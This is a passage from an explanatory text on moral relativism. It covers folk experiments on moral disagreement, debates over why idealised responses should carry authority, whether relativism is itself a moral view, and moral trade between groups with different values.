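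Egan's theory therefore gives Ann and Cara a common subject but, like López de Sa's repair, it makes their argument worthwhile only while they might be alike. If they know that they differ, they still have a practical conflict over the robber. Cara can oppose Ann without thinking that Ann has made a mistake, and they can still campaign for different verdicts or look for a sentence for him that both could tolerate.

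Many people will find this too little, because they think one of the two must be wrong about the robber. Björnsson and Finlay doubt that ordinary intuitions reliably distinguish contradictory beliefs from practical conflicts, so this reaction may not be good evidence against relativism. Egan has said he worries about having defended the same treatment of so many different subjects, and a theory that works for judgements about the taste of Vegemite may not work for judgements about punishment.

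### How ordinary people judge such disputes

Philosophers on all sides have often assumed that ordinary people think moral questions have a single correct answer. Early experiments supported this assumption. In a study by Shaun Nichols (2004), John says that it's okay to hit people just because you feel like it, and Fred says that it isn't. About 78% of participants said that one was right and the other wrong, and the rest said that there is no absolute fact of the matter. Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley (2008) told participants that someone else disagreed with their moral opinions. In 70% of the moral cases, participants answered that the other person was surely mistaken.

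Sarkissian, Park and colleagues suspected that participants in these studies were imagining disputes between people from their own culture. They point out in *Folk Moral Relativism* (2011) that someone who hears two people disagree about whether January is a winter month will probably conclude that one of them is wrong, unless she realises that one lives in America and the other in Australia.

They asked 223 students at Baruch College in New York to consider two horrible acts. In one, a man kills his youngest child because he finds the child unattractive. In the other, a man tests a new knife by stabbing a passer-by. A classmate thinks the act is wrong, and somebody else thinks it is permissible. For some participants this other person was Sam, an ordinary student at their college. For others he was a Mamilon, from an imaginary warrior tribe in the Amazon, or a Pentar, an alien who cares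 mainly about increasing the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that at least one of the two judges must be wrong:

| Who thinks the act is permissible | Average agreement that at least one must be wrong |
|---|---|
| Sam, a fellow student | 5.4 |
| A Mamilon | 4.4 |
| A Pentar | 3.2 |

The less the judges had in common, the more willing participants were to say that both could be right. Sarkissian and colleagues found the same pattern among 151 students in Singapore. *Folk Moral Relativism*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists a successful replication by Cova and colleagues in 2018. Joshua Knobe, one of the original researchers, reported in a discussion for the National Humanities Center that asking whether one belief had to be "incorrect" gave the same result.

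But responses varied widely within each group, with standard deviations of more than two points on the seven-point scale. An average of 4.4 could come from a mix of participants who firmly believed that one judge was wrong and others who firmly believed that both could be right.

Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk Moral Objectivism*, propose another explanation, which is that participants may have thought the Mamilon misunderstood what had happened, for instance by taking the stabbing as part of a ritual the victim had agreed to. The two judges would then be assessing different acts, and could both be right even if morality were the same for everyone. When Sousa and colleagues repeated the experiment and asked participants how they thought the judges understood the act, the answers supported this explanation. When they changed the design to deal with such misunderstandings, most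 of the apparent relativism disappeared, and high proportions of participants said that only one judge was correct.

This is a serious criticism, because a dispute is radical only if both sides understand the facts. It suggests that many people who seem to be relativists about stabbing are really allowing for ignorance. But stabbing a stranger to test a knife is about as uncontroversial as a moral case can be, and people may think differently about issues that divide their own society. Scientific American's *Is Moral Relativism Really a Problem?* reports a study in which about 64% of responses were relativist. Around half of the participants said that two people who disagreed about whether abortion is permissible were both right, and more than two thirds said so when the two came from different cultures.

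Research summarised by Moss et al. (2025), in *Signaling intolerance*, suggests that people treat some moral questions as objective and others as relative, and that they differ over which are which. Their judgements seem to depend partly on how much agreement they see. Ayars and Nichols, in *Rational learners and metaethics*, found that people use consensus about a moral claim as evidence of whether it is true universally or only relatively. People therefore seem to make roughly the inference from disagreement to relativism that Sturgeon found puzzling.

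None of these results shows that relativism is true, but they bear on which relativist theory best describes ordinary speech. Truth relativism would lead us to expect participants to assess every claim by their own standard, so those who condemn the stabbing should say that the Pentar is mistaken. Many of them in the original experiment did not. Contextualists can say that these participants were asking what was true by the alien's standard, as an anthropologist might. Sousa and colleagues' results make this explanation less necessary, since participants may have thought that the alien had misunderstood.

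The argument against contextualism also assumes that if two people disagree, at least one of them must have said something incorrect. Justin Khoo and Joshua Knobe tested this assumption in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Semantics* (2018). They found cases of moral conflict in which people were inclined to say that the speakers disagreed, but not that at least one of them had to be incorrect.

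## Why a group's idealised verdict should have authority

Suppose that, under ideal conditions, the members of Ann's like-minded group would favour letting the robber off. Ann might accept this and still ask why it should matter to her. None of these people are in ideal conditions, and most have never heard of the robber. An ideal-response theorist has to explain why the responses people would have in those conditions count for more than their actual responses. A relativist also has to explain why Ann should follow her group's responses, and what to think of groups whose responses are appalling.

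### Enoch's question

The obvious reason to idealise is that people make mistakes. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* rejects the naive relativist view that an act is wrong for anyone who disapproves of it. If this view were true, everyone's moral attitudes would already be correct for them, so nobody could make moral progress and reflection would be pointless.

In *Why idealize?*, Enoch (2005) argues that ideal-response theorists need a better reason than this. He compares idealising with checking that a watch's battery is charged. Someone who wants to know the time has good reason to check, because a charged battery helps the watch track the time accurately. But if the watch's reading *made* it a certain time, any reading would be correct, even with a dying battery, and nobody would have this reason to replace the battery.

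A realist can say that it makes sense to trust informed and careful people because they are better at noticing what is valuable. An ideal-response theorist needs a different explanation, because she thinks there is no value independent of idealised evaluators' responses for them to notice.

A defender of idealising might say that it gives the right verdicts, since it avoids the conclusion that burning witches is right wherever people approve of it. Enoch grants for the sake of argument that the verdicts are right. But many theories could in principle give the same verdicts, so a theory needs something else in its favour, or its idealisation is ad hoc.

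Lewis appealed instead to the way people ordinarily defend their evaluative claims. If someone praises a life of complete solitude but has no idea what it would be like, we don't take his opinion seriously until he has imagined it properly. Enoch accepts that people reason like this, but he thinks they do so because they assume, perhaps wrongly, that there are independent facts about value and that imagination helps to find them.

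Enoch also thinks that the usual reasons for connecting value with people's responses support connecting it with their *actual* responses. Peter Railton, for example, held that what is good for a person must suit or engage her. Enoch replies that this connects her good with the person as she is now, not with an imaginary, better-informed adviser. He suspects that theorists would never have idealised if actual responses had given acceptable verdicts.

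He makes an exception for theorists who want to revise the ordinary idea of value. They can admit that people assume there are independent facts, deny that there are any, and keep as much of the ordinary practice as possible, including trusting informed people. The exception is large, because Lewis, Brandt and several other well-known ideal-response theorists offered their theories in this spirit.

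### Wanting a thing as it really is

Sobel (2009) argues in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that theories of what is good for a person, at least, have a simpler reason to idealise. Suppose researchers want to find out which flavour of ice cream Ann likes best. They might have her rinse her mouth between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order in case toothpaste affects the first taste. They could do this in a double-blind test, with no opinion about which flavour ought to win. The precautions help Ann respond to what each flavour is really like.

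This example involves independent facts, as the watch does, but they are facts about how the ice cream tastes. Nobody has to assume that one flavour is best regardless of what Ann likes. Sobel thinks that idealisation does the same for larger choices. A woman may long to marry her high-school sweetheart without realising that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. In a sense, she wants a marriage she has imagined rather than the one she would get. Sobel argues that informed desires are more genuinely for their objects, so someone who thinks that value depends on desire has a good reason to give these desires special authority. He finds the idea in the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who described a person with a "perfect forecast" of what getting something would be like.

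Sobel argues that such desires need not seem alien to the person they are supposed to guide. If Ann would love butter pecan ice cream, it suits her even if she has never thought of trying it. Visitors to a town ask people with similar tastes where to eat, and it would be strange to refuse to ask because the answer might create new desires. Sobel also doubts that theorists idealised in order to get the verdicts they wanted. Critics often complain that nobody can know what a fully informed person would want, so anyone trying to rig the verdicts would have chosen a standard that is easier to consult.

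Sobel's reply is persuasive about ice cream, but he had earlier argued that nobody could learn what every life open to her would be like. He accepts that it would damage the theory if there were no intelligible way to provide the forecast.

The forecast also justifies only some of the ideal conditions. Firth's observer has to be disinterested and dispassionate as well as informed. A jealous man might know exactly what his rival's ruin would be like and want it for that reason. He wants the ruin as it really is, so a theorist who wants to exclude his desire from morality needs a separate reason for requiring impartiality.

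Enoch was not persuaded by Sobel and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. The philosopher Dale Dorsey thinks both critics and defenders of idealisation have overlooked that it can play very different roles in a theory. This seems right, because telling Ann what an option is like differs from stopping her from favouring her friends, and a good reason for one may not be a reason for the other.

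### Conditions people already rely on

In *Realism and Response-Dependence* (1991), Philip Pettit suggested another way to choose the ideal conditions. Suppose a scarf looks red to Ann and brown to Ben, or red to Ann in the shop and brown at home. People normally assume that something has interfered with at least one of these responses, and they look for it. They may find that the shop has tinted lights or that Ben is colour-blind. For Pettit, favourable conditions are those without the kinds of interference that would lead people to discount a response when they resolve such discrepancies. People's practice therefore determines which conditions are favourable, so philosophers don't have to list them in advance.

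This makes idealisation look less ad hoc, since people were already correcting their responses before philosophers proposed it. But this defence depends on people being able to resolve the discrepancies between their responses. Diners can explain why they disagree about the coriander in the fish soup, since coriander tastes different to different people, but the explanation doesn't show whose responses to discount. Ann and Cara may find nothing interfering with their responses to the robber. They could keep assuming that they have missed something, conclude that "good" doesn't pick out a single property, or agree that it picks out one property for Ann's group and another for Cara's. The practice of correcting responses gives them no way to choose among these options, because its purpose was to bring their responses together and it has failed.

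If Ann's group and Cara's each resolved only the discrepancies among its own members, they might also end up with different ideal conditions. One group might discount judgements made in anger, and the other might discount the judgements of people too timid to get angry.

A community can also discount the wrong people. In 1851 the American physician Samuel Cartwright claimed that slaves ran away because of a disease he called drapetomania. If a slave-owning community treats a longing for freedom as an illness, it can resolve its disagreements by ignoring anyone who longs for freedom. Pettit can correctly reply that Cartwright was wrong about medicine. But a community might instead discount sympathy for slaves as sentimentality, and it is less clear what factual error that would involve.

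Ben-Moshe also starts from existing practices, but he seeks a standard of morality in particular. Following Adam Smith, he traces it to the desire to be worthy of approval. Suppose a mother praises her son for a drawing that his brother made. The son may enjoy the praise at first, but he will probably become dissatisfied with it because she has her facts wrong. Later, even her praise for his own drawings may not fully satisfy him, since she is his mother, and he may want the opinion of someone with no stake in the matter. Ben-Moshe thinks people learn in this way to imagine an impartial spectator who knows the relevant facts. The spectator need not be omniscient, so ordinary people can hope to work out how he would respond.

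Ben-Moshe uses this account to answer Enoch. Our first assessment of our behaviour is other people's approval or disapproval. We then discover that the people judging us are sometimes ignorant or biased, and we correct for this by imagining a spectator who is neither. He argues that since approval constituted the initial assessment, we may assume that the spectator's approval constitutes what is morally appropriate.

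Enoch would dispute the last step, because an impartial stranger may simply be better than the boy's mother at noticing whether the drawing is good. Ben-Moshe admits that he hasn't conclusively ruled this out. He is writing partly for people who already doubt that there are independent moral facts, and he has at least shown them how idealisation could develop from something they do anyway.

He still has to explain how impartiality within one society becomes impartiality towards everybody. He points out that even slaveholders think someone judging between two slaveholders should be impartial. Better information and more sympathy could then lead them to extend that impartiality to the slaves. His example is John Newton, an English captain of slave ships who later became an abolitionist. In a 1788 essay, Newton wrote that he had often slept in African towns, in a house full of goods with only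 a mat for a door, and had felt safer than he would have in London. He also described the captives' terror, and their fear that the white men had bought them to eat.

Information and sympathy may well have changed many slaveholders' minds, but it doesn't follow that they would have changed everyone's. A man could know all that Newton knew, judge fairly between slaveholders, and still deny that slaves' interests count. Ben-Moshe's universal spectator would condemn him, because that spectator considers everyone whom an act affects. But if the ideal conditions include this concern for everyone, they already include the moral principle that the slaveholder rejects. Ben-Moshe insists that he assumes only a commitment to impartiality, not how far it extends, but then it is hard to see what guarantees that it will extend to the slaves.

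### What makes the conditions special

Lillehammer (2000), in *Revisionary Dispositionalism and Practical Reason*, argues that the problem is more general. He criticises the theorists whom Enoch exempted, who want to revise the ordinary idea of a reason so that it no longer requires independent normative facts. They have to explain why people's responses in the theorists' chosen conditions give those people reasons, when their responses while drunk or furious do not.

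If the set of conditions C is special because people in C favour what they independently have reason to pursue, then there are independent normative facts after all. If C is special in itself, whatever anyone thinks of it, that is also an independent normative fact. The theorist could say instead that C is special because people in some further set of conditions, C*, would favour relying on C. But then she has to explain what makes C* special, and she can go on adding conditions forever without explaining why any of them is special. She could also let C and C* be the same, so that fully informed people would endorse relying on full information, but that would reassure only someone who already trusted fully informed people.

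We can define "red" by how things look to most people in daylight because a colour word that most people can apply is useful. A definition based on a few people with exceptional eyesight would be less useful. But if we also choose the conditions for defining reasons by what is useful, we assume that our purposes are worth serving, when those conditions were supposed to determine which purposes are.

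Lillehammer thinks that a realist can escape this trouble, because realists already believe in basic normative facts. If a realist says that preventing torture matters because it prevents cruelty, and someone asks why preventing cruelty matters, the realist can call that a basic fact. A theorist who wants to avoid such facts can't stop there.

She could reply that C doesn't have to be privileged. Ann cares more about her informed responses than about her drunken ones, and Sobel has described a real difference between them, because the informed ones are more truly for their objects. Lillehammer rejects this kind of reply because he thinks that if responses in unprivileged conditions can confer reasons, responses in any other conditions would confer them equally well.

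That seems too quick, because the theorist can say which conditions *she* uses to define "reason" and why most people are interested in them. But her explanation will satisfy only people who share that interest. A group that cared more about the responses of people who had fasted and prayed could define reasons by those responses, and the theorist couldn't tell its members that they had overlooked a fact about which conditions really count.

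### The group, the individual and the dissenter

Even if the theorist can justify idealising, she still has to explain why Ann should follow a group's idealised verdict instead of that of her own idealised self. The two verdicts never differ if everyone in the group would agree exactly, so the problem arises only for looser groups, such as the one in which a hundred people would agree with Finn on all but one question.

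The reasons for idealising don't favour the group's verdict in that case. Sobel gives special authority to Finn's informed desires because they are Finn's own and he knows what he wants. Neither is true of the majority's desires. Visitors ask people with similar tastes where to eat because those people's responses are evidence of what the visitors would enjoy. Once Finn knows how he would respond under ideal conditions, he no longer needs evidence from other people's responses.

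A defender of the group's authority could say that people need common rules, and that each of them therefore has to accept some verdicts they don't share. This is a good reason for people to obey the laws of their town. But the people who need common rules are those who live together, and they may not be like-minded. Even if a farmer in Peru and a dentist in Oslo would agree about most things, the farmer gains very little by deferring to the dentist.

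An ideal-response theory also explains well how someone can be right when she disagrees with her neighbours. The lone opponent of slavery is an example. If her neighbours would come to agree with her once they were informed and impartial, then slavery is bad for their group, and she has understood their values better than they have.

But suppose her neighbours would still favour slavery. If the theorist relativises value to the whole society and lets the majority decide, the dissenter is wrong. If the theorist requires unanimity instead, neither slavery nor its abolition is good for the society. If the theorist relativises value to like-minded groups, the dissenter belongs to a different group from her neighbours, possibly a group of one. She and her neighbours are then each right about what is good for their own group.

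This gives her less than she wanted. When she says that slavery is wrong, she means that her neighbours ought to free their slaves too, even if they are the majority. She can still say this truly by her own group's standard, but they can deny it just as truly by theirs.

### A group that would endorse cruelty

If value is relative to groups, then torture would be good relative to Caligula and his admirers if they knew exactly what their victims feel, made no errors of reasoning, and still favoured it. Hopster may be right that real people would seldom reach such a state, but a theorist who relativises value to groups can't rule it out by definition.

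Lillehammer suggests that how much we defer to an informed person depends on what she chooses. Her free decision to break a minor promise plausibly settles what she has reason to do, while a free decision to start a universal holocaust plausibly does not. Lillehammer calls these only first impressions and says little would follow for realism if they were false, though few people will find the second easy to give up.

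A relativist can answer that calling torture good *for Caligula's group* only describes what its members would favour. The description doesn't express approval of the torture or give anyone a reason to permit it. Ann can condemn the torturers by her own group's standard, as Brandt's definition allows, and help to stop them.

But Caligula still makes no mistake. He has overlooked nothing about the prisoners, and what he says about torture is true by the standard he uses. He can also condemn Ann by that standard for interfering with his pleasures, and from outside both groups, her condemnation and his would look exactly alike.

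How bad this is depends on what people want from condemnation. Bernard Williams considered a man who treats his wife badly and doesn't care that he does. Williams thought we could call this man selfish or brutal but couldn't truly say that he had a reason to treat her better, unless sound deliberation from his existing concerns would lead him to want to. We can likewise call Caligula cruel, dangerous and hateful without claiming that he has reasoned badly.

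Many people will still think that Caligula has a reason to stop, and that his not caring about it is part of what is wrong with him. A realist can say this, although saying it won't influence Caligula either. The relativist has to treat the claim as an expression of how strongly we oppose him, or as a truth about *our* reasons for stopping him.

### If our own dispositions had been different

If value depends on our dispositions, it may seem that we could make torture good by changing them. Suppose that adding a drug to the water supply would make everyone favour torture, even after full reflection. Hardly anyone thinks that adding the drug would make torture good.

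The theorist can avoid this result, as before, by fixing the standard to the dispositions we actually have now. Peter Vallentyne argued in 1996 that a theorist who fixes the standard this way for all people, times and possible worlds ends up with the sort of objective moral property that realists believe in. Lillehammer disagrees, because our responses still determine *which* property it is.

Fixing the standard to our actual dispositions protects our judgements about what would happen if we changed. But after the drug has taken effect, people could fix the standard to *their* new dispositions. They would say that torture is good and that it was good even in our day, when people were too squeamish to see it. Their statement would be as true in their sense as ours is in ours. Everyone can use "actual", much like "here", to pick out their own position, but this doesn't make anyone's position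 better.

Fixing the standard by people's actual dispositions helps even less with groups that already exist. Caligula's admirers have their dispositions in the actual world, so a theorist who relativises value to groups has to fix one standard for them and another for us.

In *How Relativism Got Meta*, Sepielli reports a related objection to Street from his former student Jared Riggs. Street defends her view partly by appealing to the intuition that our moral beliefs are largely on track. But few people would find her explanation of why they are on track intuitive, because it implies that if nature or upbringing had given us completely different attitudes, those would have been on track too. A theorist who fixes the standard can deny that the other attitudes would have been correct in *our* sense, but she can't say that people with those attitudes would have been any worse placed than we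 are to find out what is good.

### Whether relativism is itself a moral view

Sepielli thinks that idealising and fixing the standard do not address the main problem with relativism. Following Dworkin, he treats relativism as a position within ethics, like utilitarianism. Utilitarians think the rightness of an act depends on how it affects well-being, and relativists think it depends on somebody's attitudes. The relativist therefore has to give a moral explanation of why those attitudes should determine whether an act is right.

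Suppose Caligula's guards killed him. Whether they did the right thing seems to depend on what he would have done if he had lived and whether they could have stopped him some other way, not on what a stranger two thousand years later would think. Sepielli finds it hard to see why the stranger's opinion should matter.

An ideal-response theorist can answer that she isn't adding the stranger's opinion to the list of relevant facts. When Ann approves of the guards, she is thinking about Caligula's victims, and her approval explains only why their suffering counts. Sepielli replies that this just adds a layer to a moral explanation. Similarly, someone might think an act is right because it follows certain rules, and that those rules matter because following them makes people better off. The second claim explains the first, but it is still a claim within ethics.

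In *More on Relativism*, Sepielli answers a critic, Lew Godwin, who thinks that utilitarianism and relativism address different kinds of question. Godwin says that utilitarianism supplies a standard of right and wrong, whereas relativism is only the claim that right and wrong always depend on some standard. Sepielli replies that each theory comes in both forms. A utilitarian may claim only that acts are right when they maximise well-being, or may add that the property of being right is *identical* to the property of maximising well-being. A relativist can likewise claim only that rightness depends on attitudes, or add that it is identical to some fact about them.

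A relativist can report neutrally that torture is good by the standard of Caligula's group. But if she adds that Ann has no better claim to be right than Caligula has, she has taken a moral position, and Ann can demand a moral argument for it. Relativism may still be true, but a relativist can't present it as a neutral report from outside the dispute.

Sepielli also suggests why people might take relativism for a view from outside ethics. They may think of morality as law, which needs a lawgiver, and relativism seems to supply one. But idealised evaluators can't be lawgivers, because nobody is in ideal conditions to lay down a law. Rent control is still the law even if a better-informed mayor would oppose it. Similarly, Ann's group hasn't ordered her to let the robber off. Its authority would have to come from the quality of the responses its members would have in ideal conditions, and Enoch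 and Lillehammer ask what makes those responses so good.

Godwin says that a relativist, as such, can't say what right and wrong depend on until someone has specified a standard. But once the standard is specific enough, there may be no moral question left to ask. The answer to "Is it right, by the utilitarian standard, to maximise well-being?" is yes by definition. "Would Ann's group favour letting the robber off under ideal conditions?" is harder to answer, but it is a question about psychology.

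Even if Ann knew what every group would favour, and so knew every group-relative truth about the robber, she might still wonder what to do with him, much as Clarke-Doane's visitor still has to decide whether to kill one person to save five. A relativist could tell her to go by her own group's standard because it is hers. But if "should I go by my group's standard?" means "would my group favour my doing so?", the answer is probably yes for both Ann and Caligula. If it means something else, the relativist hasn't said what. The relativist may have to agree with expressivists that Ann is making a decision and that no further truth could settle it.

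### When no shared truth settles the matter

*Robust realism* (2026), a course handout, sets out a principle Enoch calls Impartiality. When a conflict rests only on preferences, the people involved should look for an impartial solution, and it would be wrong for either to insist on getting their way. For example, if Ann wants to play tennis and Cara wants to go to the cinema, they might toss a coin. Enoch uses the principle against theories on which moral judgements just report preferences of this kind. If those theories were right, we should settle moral disagreements impartially too, but nobody thinks we should toss a coin with Caligula over whether to torture someone.

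A relativist can reply that tossing a coin treats Ann and Caligula equally but gives no weight to the prisoner on the rack, so it isn't impartial in any sense that Ann has to respect. Ann's informed concern for the prisoner is also very different from a passing wish to play tennis. But the relativist has to admit that this conception of impartiality is part of Ann's standard, and Caligula may not share it.

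The same is true of toleration. Relativists need not tolerate everyone, though people sometimes assume they must, on the grounds that nobody's values are better than anyone else's. If the members of Cara's group would favour imposing their values on others, imposing them is good for Cara's group. Whether Ann should tolerate them depends on what *her* group would favour, and it may favour tolerating their taste in music but not their treatment of prisoners. Wong treats accommodation, a commitment to living peacefully with people of other moral outlooks, as a value in its own right. Someone who holds it has a moral reason to compromise even when she could win, but relativism alone doesn't supply that reason.

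Groups may also compromise because both would gain. Suppose that two groups share a town and have to agree on what to do about reformed robbers and about fights over insults. Here are some invented figures for how much each group cares about getting its way, out of ten:

| | Ann's group | Cara's group |
|---|---|---|
| Getting its way about robbers | 8 | 3 |
| Getting its way about insults | 2 | 7 |
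| Average result of tossing a coin for each issue | 5 | 5 |
| Ann's group decides about robbers, Cara's about insults | 8 | 7 |

Both groups do better by trading than by tossing coins. They don't need to agree about values or measure them on a common scale, because each can judge by its own standard that it has gained. Toby Ord calls arrangements like this moral trade.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think that trade of this kind could achieve much of what people value even if their values never converge, but only under certain conditions. The parties' values must be compatible enough for both to gain, as they might be if one group mainly wanted to preserve nature on Earth and another wanted to settle distant planets. Power must be spread widely enough that people with different values have something to offer, and the parties must be able to rely on one another to keep their agreements.

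Moorhouse and MacAskill are especially worried about threats. Caligula's group might offer not to torture its prisoners if Ann's group pays, and might even take more prisoners to have more to offer. Ann's group would be better off paying than letting the torture happen, but worse off than if Caligula's group could not have made the threat. Groups would therefore need some way to prevent threats before any trading began.

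Even without threats, the terms of trade depend on what each side can offer or refuse. Slaveholders who already control the slaves' labour have little reason to bargain with them, and an animal can't bargain at all. The bird on the Hopi child's string would be protected only if someone in the negotiations cared about it and was willing to give something up for it.
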